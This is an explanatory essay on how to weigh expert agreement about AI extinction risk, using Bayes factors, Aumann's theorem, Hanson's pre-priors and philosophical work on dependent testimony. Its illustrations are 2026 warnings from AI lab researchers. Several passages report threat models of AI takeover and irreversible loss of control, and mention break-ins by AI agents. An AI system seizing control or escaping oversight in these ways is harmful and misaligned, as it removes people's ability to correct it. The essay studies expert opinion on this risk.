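# How to update on expert agreement about AI extinction risk when the experts share priors

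## The warnings of September 2026 and the terms needed to weigh them

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction. Others who know the technology well think the idea is fantasy. People outside the field can rarely settle the matter by checking the arguments, so they tend to rely on the fact that a number of well-informed people agree. How much that should count depends on why they agree. Their agreement is strong evidence if each of them reached the conclusion from separate evidence, but much weaker if they all started from the same assumption or picked the conclusion up from each other. The same goes for experts who agree that the danger is small.

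### The warnings and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had worked there for about four months, after more than two years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On X he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of the posts, includes his claim that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Other researchers then took up this claim. Coxon was reporting other people's belief, and he attached no probability to it.

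The probability came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Within an hour and a half, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he worried about systems that might soon improve themselves.

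Coxon's colleagues and researchers from rival companies also commented. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that more senior people are generally more concerned. Anna Wang, who moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He saw several ways for AI to go badly for humanity but did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction.

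Two better-known figures lent support on 9 September. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that day and wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*).

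Little of this would have surprised anyone who followed the field. Fortune (2026) counted the episode as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. The size of the audience was new, at more than 150 million views within two days. It was also new for a serving head of alignment science to publicly back a colleague who had just quit in protest.

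Sceptics replied just as fast. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies think. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, saw less reason to think those people know much about how the world works outside their speciality. He wrote that he had never seen any of them give a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing everyone. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) went further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom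 loop". Some critics called it marketing, though Coxon had left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made the narrower complaint that the post was vague and offered no proof, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg's observation that Coxon had revealed no non-public information. This matters because the best reason to defer to insiders is that they have seen things outsiders have not. Axios made that argument, saying that people who work with unreleased models sound increasingly frightened and that it would be reckless to ignore them, even though their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". A listener therefore has good evidence that many insiders are worried, but can only guess whether the worry comes from anything they have seen in private.

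The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, is in this position. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, but said he was neither an expert nor especially alarmed. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gave this as his reason: "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it." Climate change had always troubled him more, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and had thought about the subject much more than he had. How far should someone like him change his view on learning that these people agree?

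### Prior, posterior, odds and Bayes factor

In probability theory, a person's *prior* for a claim, such as that AI will kill everyone within the next ten years, is the probability they give it before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Their *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in *odds*, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

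The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false, and it multiplies the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a listener starts at 5%, which makes odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. The evidence is that researchers at several laboratories agree the danger is serious. The listener estimates a 95% chance of hearing this if AI is going to kill everyone, and a 20% chance if it is not. The Bayes factor is 95/20, or 4.75. Multiplying 1/19 by 4.75 gives odds of 0.25, which is a posterior probability of 20%.

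Counting cases gives the same answer. AI kills everyone in 100 of 2,000 imaginary worlds. Researchers warn of extinction in 95 of those 100 worlds and in 380 of the 1,900 where people survive. Of the 475 worlds with a warning, 95, or one in five, end in extinction.

These inputs are invented, and the result depends most on the 20%, which is the probability that AI researchers would agree in this way even if the danger never came to anything. Someone who thinks such people would sound the alarm almost regardless might put it at 90%. The Bayes factor then drops to about 1.06, and the listener moves from 5% to 5.3%. The number and sincerity of the warnings are the same in both calculations. Much of the quarrel between Marcus and the people he criticises is, in effect, about this probability.

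Evidence against the claim has a Bayes factor below one. Suppose a listener at 20% learns that a different group of experts considers the risk negligible, and judges that such a consensus is 4.75 times more likely in a world where people survive. The Bayes factor is then 1/4.75, and the listener's probability falls back to 5%.

A reader's prior should already reflect what they knew before the warnings. Someone who had read the July letter knew that many laboratory employees were worried and had presumably adjusted for it. For that person, the September posts are evidence only to the extent that they add something new, such as Hubinger's figure or the remark that senior staff worry more. Someone who first heard of any of this on 9 September has more new evidence and may reasonably update further.

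### What a p(doom) figure is a probability of

People in the field often state their view as a *p(doom)*, an informal name for the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Published estimates range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, who has offered several such numbers, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

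The definitions differ even among people the press quotes side by side. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hinton's estimate for extinction next to one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for things going "really, really badly". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes two quite different figures from Hinton alone. Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives one figure for misaligned AI and a separate one, about 8%, for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI in other ways.

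| Who | Figure | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Zeteo |
| Hinton, as advice to governments | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Hinton, April 2024 | over 50% | "the existential threat" | none given | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
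| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | none given | *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die, through takeover or otherwise | ten years from AI that makes human labour obsolete | *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | irreversible loss of control | three years | Christiano |
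| Reply to Yudkowsky and Soares | 2.6% | misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | none given | *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* |

Hubinger's figure is more than 10% over ten years, while the 10% that Hinton would give to governments covers twenty. Spread evenly, Hinton's risk comes to about 5% over ten years, so even Hubinger's lowest figure is roughly double it. Hubinger's 10%, also spread evenly, comes to about 3% over three years, so Christiano's 15% is up to five times as large, though the gap is smaller if Hubinger's own figure is higher. But Christiano's number is for losing control, which people might survive. In 2023 he put the chance of takeover at 22%, but the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at only 11%, and the death of most humans would still not be extinction.

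Some figures quoted alongside these are estimates of what AI will be able to do, not of the chance of doom. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Before comparing anyone's numbers, a listener has to fix one event and one period. Gowers fixes the event by using "x-risk" strictly for extinction caused by AI.

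### Agreement on the number, the reasons and the evidence

Even with the event and the period fixed, people can agree in three different ways.

Experts may give the same number. Headlines report this kind of agreement, but we learn little from it alone, since two people can arrive at 10% from unrelated arguments or from the gut feeling that Hinton describes.

Experts may agree in their reasons. Hubinger, Wang and Christiano come close, since all three say that nobody yet knows how to keep superintelligence under control and all three worry about AI that speeds up its own improvement. But Wang's post gives no probability, and the other two give probabilities for different events. People can also want the same thing done for different reasons. The computer scientist Cal Newport was as angry at the laboratories as anyone that week. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This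 Is Not Okay*, he called on them to stop building long-running, unsupervised agents equipped with hacking tools. But he also said he does not believe that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten human existence, so his call for a halt should not be counted as support for a high estimate of extinction risk.

Or they may respond in the same way to new evidence, that is, use the same Bayes factors. Imagine two people who both say 10%, and who then learn of another break-in by AI agents like the one in July that helped prompt Coxon to speak. The first thinks such an event is three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, and goes to 25%. The second agrees with Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the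 incidents so far have "generally been security incidents". If the second person therefore thinks a break-in is equally likely in either world, they stay at 10%.

In the opposite case, two people agree about how strong the evidence is but have different priors, which is easy to mistake for a disagreement about the evidence. If one starts at 1% and the other at 20%, and both give the break-in a Bayes factor of three, the first moves to about 3% and the second to about 43%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 40, entirely because their priors differed.

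## What agreement shows when people start from the same prior

Ana and Ben both study the risk from AI, and each puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 20%. A listener who knows their shared prior and whether they have seen the same evidence can calculate how much to update on their agreement.

### Combining two opinions

Say they both start at 5%, like the listener in the earlier example, and Ana comes across evidence with the same Bayes factor of 4.75. That takes her from odds of 1/19 to odds of 0.25, or 20%. Ben comes across different evidence of the same strength. To combine their opinions, a listener has to assume that the two pieces of evidence are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one tells you nothing more about the other. If AI is going to kill everyone, the fact that Ana found her evidence makes it no likelier that Ben found his,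 and the same goes if AI isn't going to. The chance of both turning up is then the product of the separate chances, so the Bayes factors multiply too:

combined odds = shared prior odds × Ana's Bayes factor × Ben's Bayes factor

A listener who knows only the prior and the two estimates can work out the factors. Ana's is her posterior odds divided by the prior odds, and Ben's is his posterior odds divided by the same prior odds. Putting these into the formula gives:

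combined odds = Ana's posterior odds × Ben's posterior odds ÷ shared prior odds

The division is there because Ana and Ben have each already counted the prior, and it should count only once.

If both still say 5%, the formula gives 1/19 × 1/19 ÷ 1/19, which is 1/19, so the listener stays at 5%. Ana and Ben agree, but they are only repeating the number they started with, and a hundred more people saying 5% would add nothing.

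If Ana and Ben both say 20% on separate evidence, the combined odds are 0.25 × 0.25 × 19, or about 1.19, which is a probability of about 54%. This is far above what either of them believes, but counting cases gives the same answer. Of the same 2,000 imaginary worlds, 100 end in extinction. Ana's evidence turns up in 95% of those 100 worlds and in 20% of the other 1,900, and so does Ben's. Both turn up in about 90 of the worlds that end in extinction and in 76 of those where people survive, and 90 out of 166 is 54%. Neither Ana nor Ben made a mistake in saying 20%, since each lacks the other's evidence.

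If Ana and Ben both say 20% because they read the same report, the listener should apply only one Bayes factor and stop at 20%. Ben's estimate confirms at most that Ana read the report correctly. The evidence behind real opinions often overlaps in part, so the answer is usually between 20% and 54%.

### When agreement should raise confidence above either party's

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue against averaging people's probabilities, which is many people's instinct. They use a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug, having already allowed for slips in her own calculation. An equally qualified colleague works it out independently and is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although she has just heard that someone else got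 the same answer. Easwaran and colleagues multiply the odds instead. Odds of roughly 32 to 1 and 24 to 1 multiply to well over 700 to 1, a probability of nearly 99.9%. They call it *synergy* when the combined estimate falls outside the range of the individual ones.

Their basic rule does not divide by the prior odds, which amounts to assuming that both doctors started at 50%. That assumption would be badly wrong for Ana and Ben. It would turn their two estimates of 20% into a combined 6%, because anyone who starts at 50% and ends at 20% must have seen evidence against extinction. Easwaran and colleagues therefore let the starting point vary. They imagine friends in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time, who want to know whether Saturday will be sunny. A friend who says 80% has told the others nothing new, so the group has to divide by the prior odds, which gives the formula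 above. With more than two speakers, the listener multiplies all their posterior odds and divides by the prior odds once for each speaker after the first.

Agreement should therefore push a listener past both speakers only if they have moved in the same direction from their shared starting point, and on separate evidence. The same reasoning applies when estimates fall. If Ana and Ben had each dropped from 5% to 1% for separate reasons, the listener should end at about 0.2%, well below either. If they disagree, with Ana rising from 5% to 20% and Ben falling from 5% to 1%, the listener should end at 4.6%, because the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel. Averaging their estimates would give 10.5%.

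Another of their examples is closer to the position of an ordinary listener. Three people pool what they know and agree on a probability of 70%. One stays home while the other two gather evidence separately, and each returns at 80%. After hearing from only one traveller, the person at home should adopt 80%, since the traveller knows everything they know and more. After hearing from both, they should move to about 87%, because they now benefit from two sets of evidence while each traveller has only one.

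But the travellers must report their opinions before they compare notes. Easwaran and colleagues describe someone who is 80% confident in a claim and meets two people who are 60% confident, where 50% is the neutral starting point. The first person should end at 90%. But if the other two have already updated on each other, both will say 69%, and multiplying in their odds gives 95%, because this counts each of their opinions twice.

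In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) explain that multiplying is appealing because, for opinions about objective chances, it effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own, even if you never hear what it was. They also show that laypeople can sometimes use the method to resolve disagreements between experts. Easwaran and colleagues call it a shortcut, because the full calculation requires knowing how likely each expert would be to report each possible figure if the claim were true and if it were false, and hardly anyone knows that about a stranger.

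### A listener who starts somewhere else

Few listeners share the speaker's prior. Clara thinks the whole idea of extinction by AI is far-fetched and puts it at 0.1%. She hears that a researcher has gone from 10% to 20%. The researcher's odds have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, so the evidence behind the change has a Bayes factor of 2.25. Clara should apply that factor to her own odds:

listener's new odds = listener's prior odds × (speaker's posterior odds ÷ speaker's prior odds)

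Her odds rise from 1/999 to 2.25/999, and her probability from 0.1% to about 0.22%. If she had averaged her probability with the researcher's, she would have ended at about 10%, a hundredfold increase. Nearly all of that increase would have come from the researcher's starting point rather than from what the researcher had learned.

Clara is trusting that the researcher judged the strength of the evidence correctly. If the researcher shows her the evidence, she can estimate the Bayes factor herself.

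Clara can't do any of this with only the figure of 20%. A researcher who has said 20% for ten years and one who said 1% until last month now give the same number. The first has shown her no new evidence, while the second has moved by a Bayes factor of almost 25, which would take Clara to about 2.4%. Listeners therefore learn more from a change in an expert's estimate than from the current estimate, so a reporter who asks experts for their p(doom) should also ask what it used to be.

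### Paul Christiano's changing estimates

Christiano has published estimates for long enough to test this. On the first night of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover: AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Asked how high the risk was, he found it hard to say, but he thought it was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

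| When | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15% | AI systems built by humans take over | none given |
| 2023 | about 50% | the same, if nobody makes any effort to avoid it | none given |
| September 2026 | 15% | irreversible loss of control | three years |
| November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | three years |
| November 2026 | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year |

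Christiano's view of how dangerous an unrestrained race would be seems to have hardly changed in three years. His latest three-year figure, 50%, applies only if nobody slows down, and in 2023 he also gave about 50% for a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover. The two conditions are close, though not quite the same. Comparing the latest figure with the 15% he gave two months earlier would yield a Bayes factor of 5.7, but that is too high. He hopes that governments will step in, so his overall figure must be lower than 50%.

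Paul Christiano's forecast has changed in its timing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also noticed this, writing in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016.

Christiano's reasons for changing his mind fit this reading. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. This is evidence about how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach to controlling one has better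 than even odds of working. So a listener who learns that he changed his mind has good reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a takeover within three years, but much less reason to change their estimate of what would happen if superintelligence arrived.

The evidence he cited is also public, so some listeners will already have adjusted for it and shouldn't count it again. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people rethinking their timelines after the same METR report, including the forecasters of the AI Futures Project and Patel himself, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. To the extent that they all moved because of that report, they are like Ana and Ben, who are both at 20% on the same evidence, and a listener should count the report once.

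Some changes in an expert's estimate don't reflect new evidence. When Christiano published his 2023 figures, he warned that he gave different numbers on different days, perhaps 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually because the numbers were imprecise and not because he had learned anything. Evidence that justified moving from 33% to 66% would need a Bayes factor of about four. A listener can therefore treat a change as more than noise only if it is large or comes with a reason.

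### What happens when the speakers listen to each other

So far only the listener has updated, but Ana and Ben can also hear each other. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the best-known result about this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. *Common knowledge* is a strong condition. Both people must know both posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

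To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ana says 20% and Ben says 1%. Then both know that the true situation lies in a certain set of possible situations, and in every one of them Ana's information would lead her to say 20%. Her average across the set must therefore be 20%, and this average is the shared prior updated on the fact that the true situation lies in the set. The same reasoning gives 1% for Ben. This is a contradiction, because both figures are the same prior updated on the same fact and so must be equal.

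Aumann's theorem requires more than that people be reasonable, though it is often taken to mean that reasonable people can't agree to disagree. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof, including that it is common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that each updates on it by the rules of probability. People at opposite ends of the range of views on AI risk know roughly what the others think and still disagree. At least one of the premises must therefore fail for them, and the shared prior is an obvious candidate.

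*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people with the same prior and a finite amount of information will always reach the same probability if they take turns stating their current figure and revising it in light of what the other has just said. This can take many rounds, and they may repeat the same conflicting figures until the final round.

Repeating an estimate can give the other person new information. Suppose a card numbered from 1 to 9 lies face down, and Ana and Ben each estimate the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Ana learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows how the other's numbers are grouped. The card is a 1, so Ana says one third and Ben says one half. Ben's answer shows Ana that his group is 1–4, and she says one third again. If her group had been 4–6, she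 would have known the card was the 4 and said she was certain. Ben can therefore rule out the 4, and he lowers his estimate to one third.

Ana and Ben can also agree before they have shared what they know. Suppose each tosses a fair coin, looks only at their own, and estimates the probability that the two coins match. Whichever side each of them sees, the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so both say 50%. They agree at once and meet all of Aumann's conditions, but repeating their estimates will never get them any further. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer for certain. The rule for combining opinions also gives 50%, and it fails here because the coins are not conditionally independent. The tosses don't affect each other, but given that the coins match, if Ana has heads then Ben must have heads too.

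Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. In their setting, with probability 1, a single exchange of estimates leads to the same figure as pooling all the information. The coins are an exception because Ana would say 50% whether she saw heads or tails. If each coin came up heads 60% of the time, she would say 60% on seeing heads and 40% on seeing tails. Ben could then tell from her number how her coin landed, so one exchange would be enough.

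That depends on people giving exact figures, and estimates of extinction risk are mostly round numbers. Someone who knows what an unreleased model can do and someone who knows how weak a laboratory's security is might both say 10%, even though the two facts together would justify a much higher or lower figure. To learn whether they do, a listener has to ask both people what they have seen as well as what they conclude.

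### Whether a shared prior is itself evidence

Clara ended at 0.22% because she kept her own prior of 0.1%. The researcher's prior of 10% was 111 times higher than hers in odds, while the new evidence had a Bayes factor of only 2.25. Their disagreement therefore comes almost entirely from their different priors. If a whole group of informed people starts at 10%, should Clara take that into account?

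The economist Robin Hanson has an argument that she can't simply shrug and say that people's priors differ. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose that one has a prior of 70% and the other a prior of 30%. Hanson asks what the first astronomer could reasonably have believed before finding out which prior she would get. He calls this earlier state of belief her *pre-prior*, and he requires it to fit her actual prior. If she starts from her pre-prior and learns which priors nature gave to everyone, she should arrive at the prior she actually has:

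pre-prior probability of an event, given everyone's priors = own prior probability of the event

Hanson calls this condition *pre-rationality*. If the first astronomer learned that she would get a prior of 70% and her colleague 30%, she would have to conclude that the universe was 70% likely to be infinite. If she learned that the priors were swapped, she would have to conclude that it was 30% likely. So, oddly, she has to believe that the universe is more likely to be infinite if she gets the higher prior. If she thinks that the size of the universe has no bearing on who gets which prior, the two priors have to be equal.

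Nobody believes that about the usual sources of people's starting assumptions. Hanson gives the example of a gene for optimism. You and your sister would have the same chance of inheriting it, and neither of you would be more likely to get it if optimism were justified. He thinks the same is true of attitudes that children copy from the adults around them.

If Clara starts at 0.1% because she is calm by temperament, and the researcher starts at 10% because they grew up reading science fiction, then by Hanson's argument neither is entitled to treat their own prior as the better one. The argument also applies to a prior that a group shares for reasons like these. People who picked up their fear of AI from their friends would have done so whether or not AI was dangerous, so their agreement has a Bayes factor of one, however many of them there are. The same is true of people who picked up their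 scorn for the idea from other friends.

Hanson's condition is very demanding, and he has granted that quite sensible people fail it. Someone who reasonably thinks "if a crazy person had programmed me, I would have crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational by his definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so finding a bias in the process that produced a prior is not enough reason to give it up. Few scholars have taken up the argument. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson counted 17 citations of the paper in twelve years, though he thought it was much more valuable than that count suggested. Even if Hanson is right, he shows only that Clara and the researcher should start from the same figure, not how they can work out what it is.

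A different reply accepts most of this but questions whether the researcher's 10% is a prior in Hanson's sense. It may be a prior only in the everyday sense, one that rests on a decade of thinking about whether AI systems learn the goals their developers intend and what a system with the wrong goals would do. Hanson's framework allows for this. He writes that if some children extract information from their culture better than others, the difference belongs with their information, not with their priors. When Clara divides out the researcher's 10%, she discards any such information along with the influence of temperament and science fiction.

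The difference could be large. Suppose sound reasoning that Clara has never been through accounts for a factor of ten of the 111 between her and the researcher. She should then multiply her odds by ten as well as by 2.25, which takes her to about 2.2%, about ten times as high as with the 2.25 alone. If the whole 111 came from such reasoning, she should move to the researcher's 20%.

Clara can best find out by asking what the 10% is based on. If the researcher can explain the argument, Clara can judge it and assign it her own Bayes factor. Marcus has yet to hear an argument from the industry that impresses him, so he in effect assigns a factor close to one. Gowers, who defers to people who have thought about the risk for longer, has more reason to suspect that the factor is higher. If a group's members all started from the same argument, Clara should count that argument once.

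She can also check whether the earlier reasoning led to correct predictions, since a starting point that came from luck or temperament shouldn't predict anything especially well. Mowshowitz writes that people who expected AI to advance quickly were closer than those who expected slow progress, but that even they underestimated its speed. That is some reason to take their starting assumptions about speed seriously, but weaker support for their assumptions about extinction, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about what it will do to people.

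## Whether opinions that rest on one another add up

Ana and Ben's agreement is worth much less if they read the same report than if each had separate evidence. But opinions can depend on each other in other ways, and philosophers disagree about how much a dependent opinion is worth.

### How opinions come to depend on each other

The clearest case is deference, where Ben holds an opinion because Ana does. A new employee at an AI company may adopt a team leader's fears, and a columnist who knows little about AI may adopt Marcus's doubts about such fears.

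People who have never met can also be influenced by the same text. If the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a flaw that is hard to spot, everyone it convinced has probably missed it. The same goes for people who dismissed the danger after reading the same rebuttal.

Shared training can have this effect even when people examine a question separately. *Belief Dependence*, by the philosopher Zach Barnett, describes students whose teacher explains some topics well and others badly, so they tend to get the same problems right and the same ones wrong. Security specialists learn to look for weak access controls, and may see a security failure in any incident that involves AI agents. Alignment researchers learn to look for goals the developers didn't intend, and may see those in the same incident.

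Finally, people may belong to the same social circle. Nguyen points out in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that we choose our friends because we like them and then rely on them for news. Friends are not well suited to this, because they tend to resemble each other and so to miss the same things.

### Whether a follower adds anything

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many are on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are right exactly as often as the guru, but a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

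Goldman shows this with Bayes factors. Suppose Ana says that a claim is true, and Ben then agrees with her:

Bayes factor of both opinions = Ana's Bayes factor × (chance that Ben agrees with Ana if the claim is true ÷ chance that he agrees with her if it is false)

If Ben agrees with everything Ana says, his chance of agreeing is 100% whether she is right or wrong, so the fraction is one. The fraction is also one if he agrees with her 80% of the time in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

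Ben's agreement with Ana is evidence that she is right if he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong. If he agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5. If Ana's opinion raised a listener's estimate from 5% to 20%, Ben's agreement should raise it to about 27%.

Ben can be this discerning in two ways. He may have evidence of his own, like a second eyewitness to a crime. Or he may have listened to Ana's reasons, thought of objections she had missed, and found that they failed. Goldman accepts that scientists often criticise each other, which may give a listener good reason to presume they are partly independent. But he thinks listeners often know too little about their independence to side with the larger group, especially when the numbers are fairly even. He wouldn't advise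 a layperson to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

His argument relies on three claims: a listener should judge an opinion by its Bayes factor, the opinion of a follower who would agree regardless of the truth has a Bayes factor of one, and a listener can't simply assume that experts aren't such followers.

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, trace his objection to the probabilities in the formula, which describe what it is rational for the listener to believe. The listener may not know how good a forecaster Ana is. Someone who can't forecast the weather may still be good at choosing a forecaster, and if such a person follows Ana, the listener has more reason to trust her.

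Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. Ana is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or someone who is guessing. When she says the claim is true, the listener should raise that 50% to 70%. Ben knows nothing about the claim, but he trusts 80% of experts and 20% of guessers, and he repeats what the people he trusts say. If he repeats Ana's opinion, the chance that she is an expert rises from 50% to 80%, and the listener should raise the probability of the claim to 82%.

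Goldman's formula gives the same answer. Ben agrees with Ana about 59% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, because she is more likely to be a real expert if she is right. So although Ben copied her, he is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady's objection therefore doesn't defeat the formula, but copying doesn't always make an opinion worthless. Even a thousand more people like Ben could raise the listener's confidence to 90% at most, because a real expert in Ana's position is right only 90% of the time.

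In a 2013 paper, Jennifer Lackey denies that real experts follow each other blindly. Alves and Posselt illustrate her view with three food analysts. Catarina tests a pizza that a person with coeliac disease ate before falling ill and finds gluten, but Daniel finds none. Abigail was not there, but she sides with Catarina, whom she knows and trusts. Abigail relies on Catarina completely, but in a way that Lackey calls *autonomous*. She has judged Catarina to be reliable, watches for signs of a mistake, and compares the result with what she already knows about food. Lackey concludes that Abigail's agreement adds some support for Catarina's finding.

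If Abigail unthinkingly repeated Catarina's opinion, Lackey would agree that Abigail's opinion added nothing. But someone who does that isn't forming beliefs rationally, so Lackey would not count Abigail as the equal of the other two. On this view, equally rational experts are never so dependent on each other that their opinions count as one.

### Many people who use the same method

Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from how it moves its head, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a passing chicken is female, while the millions all say it is male. A bystander should still think the two answers equally likely. Without Dawn's opinion, the bystander should be 90% sure that the chicken was male, whether one person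 or a million had said so.

People sometimes misapply methods, so a second or third user makes a mistake less likely, but more users can't make up for weaknesses in the method itself. Suppose a hundred security specialists examine a break-in by AI agents, all use the same checklist, and all conclude that it was an ordinary security failure. A listener can be confident that they used the checklist correctly. But if no question on it distinguishes an agent with its own goals from a badly isolated one, all hundred would have reached the same conclusion in either case. The same problem arises when a hundred alignment researchers all apply one theory of how AI systems acquire goals.

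Barnett therefore proposes a test that doesn't depend on who influenced whom. Two opinions count as one if the listener could have been certain, before hearing the second, that it would match the first.

His test also explains what is right in Lackey's argument. If a listener doesn't know whether Abigail will judge Catarina to be trustworthy, Abigail's agreement is new evidence and adds support. If the listener already knows that Abigail trusts Catarina, that trust is a reason to believe Catarina, but Abigail's agreement adds nothing to it. The listener would have had just as much reason to believe that the pizza contained gluten if Abigail had been ill that day and formed no opinion about it.

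An opinion can be hard to predict and still add no evidence. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die during a logic exam. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be certain what he will write, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer can learn from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. So after applying Barnett's test, a listener still has to ask, as Goldman does, whether Chad is more likely to agree with Beth when she is right than when she is wrong.

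Barnett also works out how much weight partly dependent opinions deserve. In the example, Beth and Chad each get five answers in six right, and a listener who knows nothing about the problem sees that they gave the same answer.

| How the two answers are related | Confidence that they are right |
|---|---|
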